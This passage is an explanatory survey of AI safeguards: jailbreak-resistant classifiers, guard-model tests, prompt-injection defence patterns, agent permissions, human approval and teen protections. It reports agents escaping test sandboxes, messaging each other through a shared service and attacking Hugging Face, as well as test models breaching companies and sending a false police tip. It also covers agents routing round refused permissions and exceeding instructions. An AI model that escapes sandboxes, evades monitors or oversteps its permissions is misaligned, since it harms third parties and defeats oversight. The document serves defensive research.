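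One classifier checks the prompt and a second checks the answer. After each token, the second classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the application stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold. Since the application can't undo a decision to stop, training gradually shifts from scoring each estimate separately to scoring the highest estimate so far. This teaches the classifier not to give harmless answers high estimates, even briefly.

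Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 actively took part. The researchers estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours on it (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). They were looking for a universal jailbreak, a method that gets detailed answers to nearly all dangerous questions in a field. Sharma and colleagues focus on universal jailbreaks because making a weapon takes many steps, and someone without expertise would need reliable help with most of them.

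Participants could earn up to $15,000 for getting answers to ten test questions. None of the 113 reports they submitted had answers to all ten with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give, though nine had answers to more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as an unguarded model would give, the best report had answers to five.

One participant at first seemed to have succeeded, but had benefited from a bug that let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier flagged an answer. Testing the classifier by itself would not have revealed this bug.

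The prototype was also unusable as a product because it refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's Claude.ai. The researchers built a second version with smaller classifiers and a broader list of permitted content, and tested it on chemical weapons. It blocked more than 95% of 5,681 automated attacks of kinds left out of its training, while the model without classifiers blocked 14%. It increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

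These are good results, but they come from two different versions. People spent thousands of hours attacking the prototype, while the low refusal rate was measured on the second version, which people had not attacked in the same way.

### Checking the whole conversation

Anthropic's researchers later found attacks that got past the separate classifiers because neither the prompt nor the answer looked clearly harmful without the other. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report that such attacks also made the model less capable. Claude Opus 4's score on a difficult science test fell from 74% to 49% under one attack and to 32% under another. But the gap between those two scores suggests that attackers could find versions that weaken the model less.

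The new system therefore checks each answer together with its prompt. This took 50% more computation than the old system, so the researchers put a much cheaper filter in front. The cheap filter is a linear probe, which uses numbers the guarded model already computes while writing:

p = σ(w · a + b)

Here *a* is the list of the model's internal activations at a given token, *w* contains a learned weight for each activation, and *b* is a constant. The function σ converts the result to a probability between 0 and 1. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, a probe like this takes about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 20,000 times as many.

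The probe uses a running average of its scores, so one odd word doesn't set it off. If the average passes a threshold, a version of Claude Haiku 4.5 trained as a classifier checks the exchange, and the system combines the two scores. About 5.5% of traffic reaches this second stage. The combination works better than either part alone, apparently because the two make different mistakes.

Cunningham and colleagues compared four versions:

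| Version | Computation, relative to the old system | Serious flaws found | Attempts by attackers | Refusals on ordinary traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers (old system) | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

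An attack counts as a serious flaw if it gets more than five of eight test questions answered with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. The attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version, and none of them got all eight questions answered in that much detail.

The saving in computation is large and clear. The evidence that the final version is harder to attack is weaker because it depends on only a few flaws. At the old system's rate, 198,000 attempts would turn up between three and four flaws on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none.

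The new design also accounts for less than half of the drop in refusals. Cunningham and colleagues compare the final version's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from the 2025 paper, but the old system they rebuilt for comparison refused only 0.073%. The 0.05% figure comes from a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, during which the filter ran in the background without blocking anything.

False alarms can also be more common in some subjects than in others. The probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, and the 2025 version's extra refusals were more noticeable on chemistry questions. A chemist may therefore be refused much more often than the overall rate of one in 2,000.

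Paid attackers may also miss flaws that others can find. They found no universal jailbreak for the third version in the table, but experts outside the bounty programme did, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

### Unfamiliar prompts and other languages

General-purpose guard models have done much worse in independent tests. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten open models on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones. Five of the models show the range of results:

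| Guard model | Accuracy on public prompts | Accuracy on new prompts | All harmful prompts caught | All harmless prompts allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 82.0% | 91.2% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 78.0% | 91.8% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 77.1% | 88.0% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49.9% | 65.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21.8% | 97.3% |

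Part of the fall in accuracy comes from the mix of prompts. All but ten of the new prompts were harmful, while more than a third of the public ones were harmless. A lenient filter gets the harmless prompts right by letting nearly everything through, so its accuracy will be lower on the new set even if it recognises harm just as well. This explains Llama Guard's fall because, judging by the figures, it caught between 19% and 27% of the new harmful prompts, about the same as its 21.8% overall.

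Qwen3Guard caught about 90% of the harmful prompts from public datasets but at most 36% of the new ones. Young suspects that the model had learned the patterns of public test sets, perhaps because some of their prompts were in its training data, but acknowledges that the results can't prove this.

Young argues that developers should choose a guard model mainly by how well it handles new prompts, and ranks Granite Guardian 3.2 5B best because its accuracy fell by only 6.5 points on them. But that model caught only about half of the harmful prompts in both the familiar and the new sets, and allowed only two-thirds of the harmless ones. A filter that does equally badly on familiar and new prompts will also show a small drop, so developers should check how many harmful new prompts a filter misses and how many harmless ones it blocks.

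Two of the models sometimes answered the prompt instead of returning a safety label. Granite Guardian 3.2 5B did this in 11.1% of its responses, and NVIDIA's Nemotron guard model did it in 13.6%. An application should therefore treat any output other than an expected label as a failed check and never pass that output to the user.

The exact size of these gaps is uncertain. Young tested only 145 new prompts, which gives a margin of error of about 8 points, and wrote them using approaches that seemed likely to work. Young also left out commercial services because their terms restrict this kind of testing. Islam and colleagues found a smaller fall with their own guard model. Its F1 score on the ToxicChat test set was 82.3 after training on examples from the same dataset, and 71.8 and 68.0 after training on two other datasets.

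There is less evidence about other languages. Young tested only English but cites earlier studies in which guard models consistently did worse in other languages. Young also cites an 80.9% rate of unsafe output from ChatGPT in languages with little training text. That figure measures the model rather than a filter, but it suggests that models produce the most unsafe output in the languages where filters are likely to be weakest. Translating the training examples, as Sharma and colleagues did, should help, but a developer would still need to test the filter in every language the product supports.

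### A side-by-side test

Zhou and colleagues also compared SAFESHIELD with NeMo Guardrails on 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts. Both systems ran on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, which the researchers also tested without any filters:

| | Harmful prompts blocked | Harmless prompts allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B alone | 69.0% | 98.5% |
| With NeMo Guardrails | 52.0% | 100% |
| With SAFESHIELD | 88.0% | 89.5% |

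The model blocked less with NeMo Guardrails than without it, which is odd because a filter should only add to what the model refuses. Zhou and colleagues built SAFESHIELD and also chose the settings for NeMo Guardrails, so the result may partly reflect those settings. NeMo Guardrails is a toolkit whose performance depends heavily on the rules and models a developer puts into it.

SAFESHIELD had the highest overall accuracy, at 88.75%, but half of the test prompts were harmful. If it performed at the same rates on a million requests, 1,000 of them harmful, it would stop 190 more harmful requests than the model alone and block about 90,000 more harmless ones. NeMo Guardrails blocked none of the harmless test prompts, but there were only 200 of them, so its true false alarm rate could be as high as 1.5%, or about 15,000 requests in a million.

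## Limits on what the application can accept, return and do

Training, system messages and filters lower the chance that an attack succeeds, but someone who can keep trying may still get through. Limits enforced by ordinary software can remove some failures altogether, though they also reduce what the assistant can do. If an assistant has no tool for sending email, for example, no prompt can make it send any.

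### Fixed choices and approved answers

OpenAI suggests replacing free text with a menu where possible, such as a list of films, and having the application check each selection against the list. With 500 films, users can submit only 500 different inputs, and the developer can test every one. Users can't type a jailbreak, but they also can't ask for anything the developer didn't foresee. The menu protects only that input, so if the application then fetches reviews of the chosen film, the reviews can still contain a prompt injection.

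Length limits are much weaker. OpenAI recommends limiting inputs to help avoid prompt injection and outputs to reduce misuse. An input limit of 20 tokens rules out long attacks, but with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens it still allows 100,000^20, or 10^100, different inputs. An output limit stops the model from writing a long document in one answer, but a user can ask for the parts one at a time. Both limits also hinder people with complicated questions.

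An application that returns existing support articles instead of new text can't invent a refund policy. It can still pick the wrong article or an outdated one, and it can't combine two articles to handle an unusual case.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to actions. In its action-selector pattern, the model only translates a customer's request into one of a few prepared actions, such as fetching a link to the last order. The result goes to the customer and not back to the model, so text in the order record can't influence the model. A manipulative customer can trigger only the prepared actions.

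Another of their patterns, context minimisation, deals with customers who slip instructions into their requests. Suppose someone asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and adds an instruction to offer a large discount. The model first turns the request into a database query. The application then deletes the customer's words, including the instruction, from the prompt before the model writes the quote.

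A short list of allowed actions is safe only if the application checks who is asking for each one. If "cancel an order" accepts any order number, a customer may be able to cancel someone else's. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest that the application block access to other customers' data for the whole session, whatever the model outputs.

### Giving an agent only what it needs

An email assistant is harder to restrict, because its users may want it to find the status of a project, tell regular collaborators about a holiday, or reply to a message with information from other messages. Security engineers would start with least privilege, which *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (2025) defines as giving an agent only the rights its current task requires and removing any extra rights as soon as it finishes the action that needed them.

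Many agents have far more access than their task requires. Sharma and Grossman (2026), in *AC4A*, give the example of a user who wants an agent to add one event to a calendar. The user has to grant access to the entire calendar service, which also lets the agent read and change other events. Sharma and Grossman propose separate permissions for parts of a service or web page, similar to Unix file permissions.

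Read-only access is one simple restriction. An assistant that only answers questions about an inbox doesn't need permission to send or delete emails. But a malicious email could still make it give a false answer, and a link in the answer could leak private information.

An allow-list names what the application permits and blocks everything else. For example, an assistant that can send email only within the user's company can't email secrets directly to an outsider. But Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that an attacker may instead want it to ask a coworker by email to approve something or ignore a security alert.

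Credentials, such as passwords and digital keys, also need limits. If the application keeps the key to the mailbox and uses it on the model's behalf, the model can't reveal the key. Using a separate key for each user or task limits what someone can open with a stolen one.

Agents that run code need a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with only the necessary connections. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider an agent that analyses a company's databases. Running its code in a sandbox doesn't make the agent less useful, but the agent can still disclose confidential figures in a chart, because it needs them for the analysis.

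Deciding which permissions an agent needs is often difficult. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) notes that an ordinary program does a known job, whereas an agent gets its job from a user who may know nothing about security. Software could infer the permissions from the user's request, or an administrator could set them. Inference can go wrong, but outside material can't widen the permissions if the software infers them before the agent reads any of it.

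Permissions that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. An assistant that can search for files and move them could put private files on a public drive. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) therefore recommends rules for how information passes between tools, so that text on a web page read by one tool cannot control another tool that sends email.

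### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a task in which an assistant must both read and send messages. A user asks it to summarise recent emails about Project X and send the summary to a manager. One email comes from an attacker and contains an instruction to forward another message to an outside address. An ordinary agent reads that email into the same prompt it uses to choose its next action, so it may follow the instruction.

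Beurer-Kellner and colleagues start from the principle that untrusted text an agent has read must not be able to trigger any harmful action. In their plan-then-execute pattern, the model writes a complete plan before it opens any emails. For this task, the plan is to find the emails, summarise them and send the result to the manager. The application carries out only those steps, so the attacker can't make it send a second message. But the attacker's text can still change the summary. If the plan takes a recipient's address from the emails, the attacker may be able to change that too.

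The dual LLM pattern, which the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023, uses two models. A quarantined model reads the emails and has no access to tools. Its summary goes into a variable, and a privileged model, which handles the user's request and can call tools, receives only the variable's name. The privileged model can issue a command to send that variable to the manager, and ordinary software inserts the text when it sends the message. An injection in the emails can therefore influence only the quarantined model, and can do no more than alter the summary.

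CaMeL, which Google DeepMind presented in 2025, has the privileged model write a program. For this task it would look roughly like this:

```
emails = find_emails("Project X")
summary = quarantined_model("Summarise the progress", emails)
send_email(manager, summary)
```

An interpreter, which is also ordinary software, runs the program line by line. According to *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), the interpreter enforces the planned order of actions and can also apply security policies to the data. Each value carries metadata called capabilities, which the interpreter checks against the policies to determine where the value may go. A policy for sending email might require that the recipient already has permission to read all the data used in the message. Under that policy, the interpreter blocks the summary if it draws on an email that the manager isn't allowed to see.

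When the assistant only has to sort emails, the map-reduce pattern gives stronger protection. A separate quarantined model reads each email and answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether it concerns Project X. An injection in one email can cause that email to be wrongly included or left out, but it can't affect how the assistant treats the others. This pattern doesn't work for writing the summary, because free text can carry an injection to the next step.

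| Design | What an injection in an email can still change | What the assistant gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | Any action the tools allow | Nothing |
| Plan-then-execute | The summary, and any details the plan takes from emails | Choosing new actions after reading |
| Dual LLM | The quarantined model's output | Choosing new actions after reading |
| CaMeL with policies | The quarantined model's output, but policies limit where it can go | New actions after reading, and any action a policy forbids |
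| Map-reduce | The answer about that one email | Tasks that need free text from the emails |

None of these designs ensures that the summary is true. An email could mislead the manager by falsely reporting that Project X is finished, even if it contains no instructions.

Some tasks are also incompatible with the separation. If a user asks the assistant to do whatever Ana requests in her latest email, the assistant has to take its actions from the email. Costa and colleagues call a task data-dependent if the right sequence of actions varies with what the agent finds. Agents that operate a computer through its screen constantly face this problem, because they need to see each page to know where to click. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* adapts the dual LLM pattern to such agents but doesn't try to add CaMeL's security policies. Instead, it restricts how the privileged model can call the quarantined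 one and uses redundant checks.

### What the separation costs

Costa and colleagues, at Microsoft, measured the trade-off with a system called FIDES. It attaches two labels to every piece of data: an integrity label for whether the source is trusted, and a confidentiality label for who may read it. When the system combines two pieces of data, only people who may read both can read the result:

readers(A combined with B) = readers(A) ∩ readers(B)

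Suppose an assistant summarizes two emails about Project X. Ana, the manager and the user may read the first, but only Ana and the user may read the second. Only Ana and the user may then read the summary, so a policy can block the assistant from sending it to the manager. Integrity works similarly, since combining trusted and untrusted text gives an untrusted result.

The rule has to be this strict because a model mixes all its inputs. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) identifies this mixing as a central difficulty for information-flow control, which means tracking labels and enforcing rules about them. Software can't tell which of ten emails influenced a sentence, so it has to assume they all did. One untrusted message in the prompt can then block the assistant from taking any important action for the rest of the task.

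FIDES reduces this problem by hiding data in variables when adding it to the prompt would make the prompt's labels more restrictive. If the assistant needs part of the hidden data, a quarantined model can extract it in a fixed format, such as yes or no. The inference software lets the quarantined model produce only tokens that fit the format, which leaves very little room for an injection in its output.

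On AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks with attempted prompt injections, FIDES stopped every attack when it had suitable policies. When the policy checks were turned off, attacks succeeded against all the designs, including FIDES. The policies therefore provided the security, while the hidden variables mainly helped the agent complete more tasks under them.

With policies in force, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used OpenAI's reasoning model o1. With o1, its results came close to those of a human making the decisions. With the checks off, FIDES completed 6.3% fewer tasks than the basic agent, a drop caused by the extra machinery alone. Both models are old, but the larger gain with o1 suggests that more capable models may handle hidden data better.

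*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) measures how often a secure agent has to stop and ask a person for approval. It compares agents with labels, which request approval only when an action fails a policy check, with a basic agent that has no labels. On AgentDojo, the basic agent needed 1.5 to 2.6 times as many approvals as the agents with labels and completed the same share of tasks.

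The remaining gap may be harder to close. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) finds that in systems of several agents, the way the agents are connected affects how much the controls reduce usefulness. Systems that balance direct communication with isolation lose less, but rearranging the agents can recover only part of the loss. Further improvement would require declassification, meaning rules for when software may relax a label. Each such rule also creates an opportunity to release the wrong data.

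### Guarantees by design and by configuration

Plan-then-execute guarantees that an email can't add an action to the plan, because the plan exists before the assistant reads the email. This holds for any model and any wording of the attack, provided the software that runs the plan works correctly. A sandbox's guarantee that an agent can't reach the internet usually depends on every network rule, shared service and stored credential being set up correctly, and a later change to any of them can open a route.

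CaMeL and FIDES enforce their policies without relying on a model's judgment, but people still have to write the policies and label the data. If an administrator marks a shared folder as trusted when outsiders can add files to it, the software will treat the outsiders' files as trusted too.

Controls in different components can also fail in combination, even when each works as its developer intended. *CONTINUITY* (2026) gives the example of a permission that allows an agent to act but doesn't fix where the data goes. In another example, an approval covers one exact action but comes after a compromised component has discarded the record of where the data came from.

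### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of their sandboxes during a security test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran it without the filters it uses in its products, to measure the models' full capabilities. The agents were supposed to have no internet access and no contact with one another.

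However, the agents needed to install software. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company gave them access to an internal package service, which could reach the internet to download packages. Many agents used the same credential for this service, which did not keep their activity separate.

OpenAI says the problem began in May, when agents in training started leaving messages for one another in the package service. By 26 May, some had exploited a flaw in the service to reach the internet, and an internal team noticed some of this activity around then. In late June, agents gained administrator rights over the service. A security alert on 27 June led staff to the test, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it.

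On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the service. OpenAI took it offline, removed the shared credential from new work, blocked the weaknesses it knew about and resumed its security tests on 7 July. The leaders handling the crash did not realise how significant the agents' messages were. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from OpenAI's report that the company missed or failed to act on several warnings.

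The agents were communicating again by 8 July and found another, previously unknown flaw in the package service. OpenAI's network controls blocked one agent that tried to reach the internet directly, but the agent then reached it through the package service. Over the following days, agents used credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed online and flaws in Hugging Face's own systems. They ran code on 41 of its production workers, the machines or processes that handle datasets, and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI linked the attack to its agents on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

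| Intended limit | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| No internet access | A service the agents could reach had internet access |
| No contact between agents | The same service let agents read what others had left there |
| Restricted rights in the package service | Flaws in the service let agents make themselves administrators |
| Each agent confined to its sandbox | Some agents gained full control of the virtual machine around it |

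*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the fullest outside account. Two of the investigators work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents joined the attack. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, though they accepted free use of its models. They had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Their remit did not cover OpenAI's earlier training incidents or its planned fixes.

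The two accounts differ somewhat on the agents' motive. OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions to the test. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Agents had already found a way to produce the expected answers, but wrongly believed the scorer would also check how they had got them, so the attack did not improve their scores.

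Least privilege limited the damage in at least one place. One agent obtained a credential that let it read information about a single Hugging Face server, and the system rejected its requests for more. But other agents gained the equivalent of administrator access to a whole group of servers.

OpenAI has since removed the package service from this environment. It now runs high-risk code inside virtual machines, which imitate separate computers, and restricts their network access at the sandbox and in the surrounding infrastructure. It is also isolating or replacing other shared services and using its own models to look for weaknesses. These limits still depend on configuration, but a single mistake should no longer let an agent escape the sandbox.

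### Other tests that reached real systems

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed its own security tests. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, it examined 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet and found that six of them, across three incidents, led to unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. A small trial could easily miss something that happens in about one run in 23,500.

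bne IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests* (2026) reports that a configuration error had left the internet open. The models therefore didn't need to defeat the sandbox. They assumed their targets were fictional because, as TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed* notes, their instructions described a simulation. The earliest incidents date from April, according to PBS, and involved basic weaknesses such as poor passwords. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, the day it began its review and found signs of the problem.

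Anthropic later widened the review to include tests that deliberately used the live web. ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題* describes the results, published on 9 October 2026. In one test, the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to fill in a form without submitting it, but submitted it because it expected another confirmation page. It also sent an invented tip about an unsolved murder to the police, whose system treated the tip as spam. Anthropic judged that the cases it found had minor real-world effects.

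In the form test, the only safeguard against the model submitting the form was an instruction. A browser tool that blocked submissions would have prevented the mistake whether or not the model understood the page. Anthropic has switched off internet access for all internal evaluations until it has confirmed that its safeguards and monitoring work. This also rules out tests that need the live web.

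## Human review, warnings and monitoring of use

Where software can't enforce a limit, developers often rely on a person. OpenAI considers human review especially important for code and high-stakes work, and wants developers to make sure reviewers know the system's weaknesses. Many agents also ask the user for permission before running a command or changing a file. These measures work only if people notice mistakes.

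### How well reviewers catch errors

Some of the clearest evidence comes from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms and showed them suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

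| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Researchers call this automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation despite evidence against it. Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of these cases wrong. The table doesn't show how they would have done without a suggestion.

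*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* did make that comparison, in an experiment with 223 health professionals. It found that wrong AI advice pushed their diagnostic accuracy below its unaided level, while correct advice improved their chance of a right decision by a factor of ten. That figure probably refers to the odds, since a probability can rise tenfold only if it starts at 10% or less.

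Neither result necessarily carries over to generative AI, but consultants made similar mistakes with GPT-4. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), by Dell'Acqua, McFowland, Mollick and colleagues, reports an experiment with 758 consultants. On a business problem designed to be beyond the model's abilities, consultants who used GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those who worked without it.

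People defer to a machine more when its answer is harder to check. If one answer in 200 is wrong and each check takes three minutes, a reviewer will spend an average of ten hours on checks for each error found, and will be tempted to stop long before finding one.

A more reliable system makes this worse, because it gives the reviewer less reason to look. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), an experiment with 181 recruiters, Dell'Acqua found that those with a better AI made less effort and judged job applications less accurately than those with a worse one. A better model can still result in fewer errors overall. If a model is wrong 5% of the time and reviewers catch half of the errors, 2.5% of answers go out wrong. If a better model is wrong 1% of the time and reviewers catch only a tenth of the errors, 0.9% do.

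*Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research in which people relied less on wrong AI advice if they had to make their own decision before seeing it. Explanations reduced over-reliance when they made an answer easier to check than to work out from scratch, but otherwise could increase it. A link to the exact sentence in a source is therefore probably more useful than a paragraph of reasoning. Users may dislike designs that require extra work, though. When Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested such designs on 199 people, participants gave the worst ratings to those that reduced over-reliance most.

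Doctors in real clinics may also be less suggestible than people in experiments. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which a classifier could barely distinguish the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from those of physicians who didn't. This is good evidence that the physicians weren't copying the chatbot wholesale, but much weaker evidence about whether they would catch its mistakes.

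### Approving an agent's actions

An agent may ask for permission dozens or hundreds of times a day. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of these requests, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026). An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported 93%.

People who approve most requests aren't necessarily careless. If 97 in 100 requests are harmless, a perfectly careful user will approve 97% of them. Users also reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they do object when the question is broad enough to be worth reading.

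To measure attention directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers, who thought they were taking part in an ordinary coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests. Fatigue is the obvious explanation for the drop, although the testers who click through fastest may also see the most requests.

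Anthropic ran the same commands past an automated classifier, which blocked 937 of them (89%). Its figures imply the following overlap:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Using the testers and the classifier together would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone, because the testers also missed 110 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of those 116.

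The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so real users may be more careful. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful too. Anthropic also published the study to explain why it was making the classifier, called auto mode, the default. In real use, among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode, and the two groups may have been doing different work.

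The classifier reads only the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic leaves out the agent's explanations because they could lead the classifier to approve a bad action. A quick first check flags 8.5% of harmless actions, and a slower check of the flagged actions reduces false alarms to 0.4%.

The trade-off for this accuracy on harmless actions was that the checks let some unauthorised actions through. In Anthropic's earlier tests, the two checks together missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. With so few cases, the true rate could be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but treated a vague request as permission. For example, it might take an instruction to tidy up code changes as consent to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic concedes that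 the classifier is "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully, and still recommends human review of high-stakes changes.

Requests for approval also often leave out what a careful reviewer needs to know. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of trouble with agents and users' files. Weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those cases the user had let the agent proceed without asking, and in 31 the request was uninformative, with some cases in both groups. For instance, a request to run a set-up script shows the script's name but not the commands inside it.

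An action that is harmless on its own can also be harmful as the last step of a sequence. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that a user who sees only the current step can't judge whether that is the case. It also cites work showing that the action a user approves can differ from the one the software carries out.

Refusing permission may not stop an agent either. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of people who build software, notes that agents look for another route after a refusal. Several participants described agents that stayed inside the permitted workspace but did more than the task required. The study also warns against software that learns future permissions from past approvals, because people may have approved out of tiredness or to meet a deadline.

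*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) blames the design of agents more than their users. A user has to get their own work done while checking the agent's accuracy, judging the safety of each step and foreseeing the consequences. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that some experienced users approve actions automatically more often but also interrupt the agent more often, which seems to be a compromise. This works if the agent goes wrong slowly and the damage is reversible, but not if a single command deletes a database, so developers should probably save permission requests for actions like that.

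### Disclaimers, doubt and citations

Most chatbots carry a notice that they can make mistakes. Older research on computer security gives little reason to expect this notice to have much effect. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* cites studies in which few people read the permission screens shown when they installed an app, and people accepted familiar-looking consent notices without much thought. In the app study (Felt, Ha, Egelman and colleagues, 2012), only 17% of participants paid attention to the permissions.

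Better design can make people much less likely to ignore a warning. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) recorded how people responded to more than 25 million browser warnings. Users clicked past 70% of Chrome's warnings about a site's security certificate but only 33% of Firefox's. The browsers had different users, which may explain some of the gap. Still, a notice that looks the same under every AI answer, whether the answer is right or wrong, is among the easiest to ignore.

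Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) tested a disclaimer more directly in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* They had 400 people answer logic and estimation questions, see a model's advice, and answer again. Some people saw a warning against relying on the model too much. Others saw the advice with uncertain passages highlighted, or advice that left out the final answer. These measures made people less likely to follow wrong advice but generally no better at telling when to follow the model's advice, so a warning may also lead people to reject correct advice.

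Expressing doubt about a particular answer may be more useful than giving a general warning. Kim, Liao, Vorvoreanu and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people medical questions, some with answers from an AI search tool. When the tool's answers began with wording such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less often and got more questions right. Impersonal wording such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. The benefit depends on whether the model is more likely to be wrong when it expresses doubt, because hedging every answer would not show users which ones to check.

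In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), Ding, Facciani, Joyce and colleagues showed people a chatbot's answers with zero, one or five citations. People trusted the answers more when there were citations, even randomly chosen ones, but those who checked the citations trusted the answers less. Hardly anyone follows a chatbot's links, so an unsupported answer may do more harm with a citation than without one.

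### A worked case: safeguards for teenagers

Products for teenagers combine many of these measures, and an independent group has tested one of them in detail. OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026. The company promised in *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) to move users into the product automatically if they gave an age from 13 to 17 or if its system estimated that they were under 18. It also promised reminders to take breaks, alerts to parents in some high-risk situations, and a chatbot that would not encourage emotional dependence or imply that it had feelings.

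The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the non-profit Common Sense Media, ran more than 4,000 prompts, about half before the launch and half after. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* rates the product an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18.

**Crisis referral.** Three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance which of 390 mental health prompts called for a crisis resource, and chose 201. Testers then sent the same prompts from accounts for 13-year-olds before and after the launch:

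| The answer included | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| A specific medical or mental health professional | 68% | 58% |
| A general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| At least one of these | 77% | 74% |
| Encouragement to tell a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

The fall from 77% to 74% could easily be chance, but the ten-point falls probably aren't. The changes also varied widely by subject. The share of answers with a hotline fell from 63% to 3% for depression and from 88% to 77% for suicide and self-harm, but rose from 4% to 58% for substance use. The chatbot also offered a crisis resource for 27 of 30 questions about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), none of which needed one.

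Common Sense Media's *How we conduct AI risk assessments* sets the institute's own standard of detecting at least 95% of clear crisis disclosures. ChatGPT fell short on three of the five severe harms tested, though the clinicians who reviewed its answers judged much of their content to be sound. It generally refused to supply methods of self-harm or plans for restricting food. Its main failure was in directing teenagers to sources of help.

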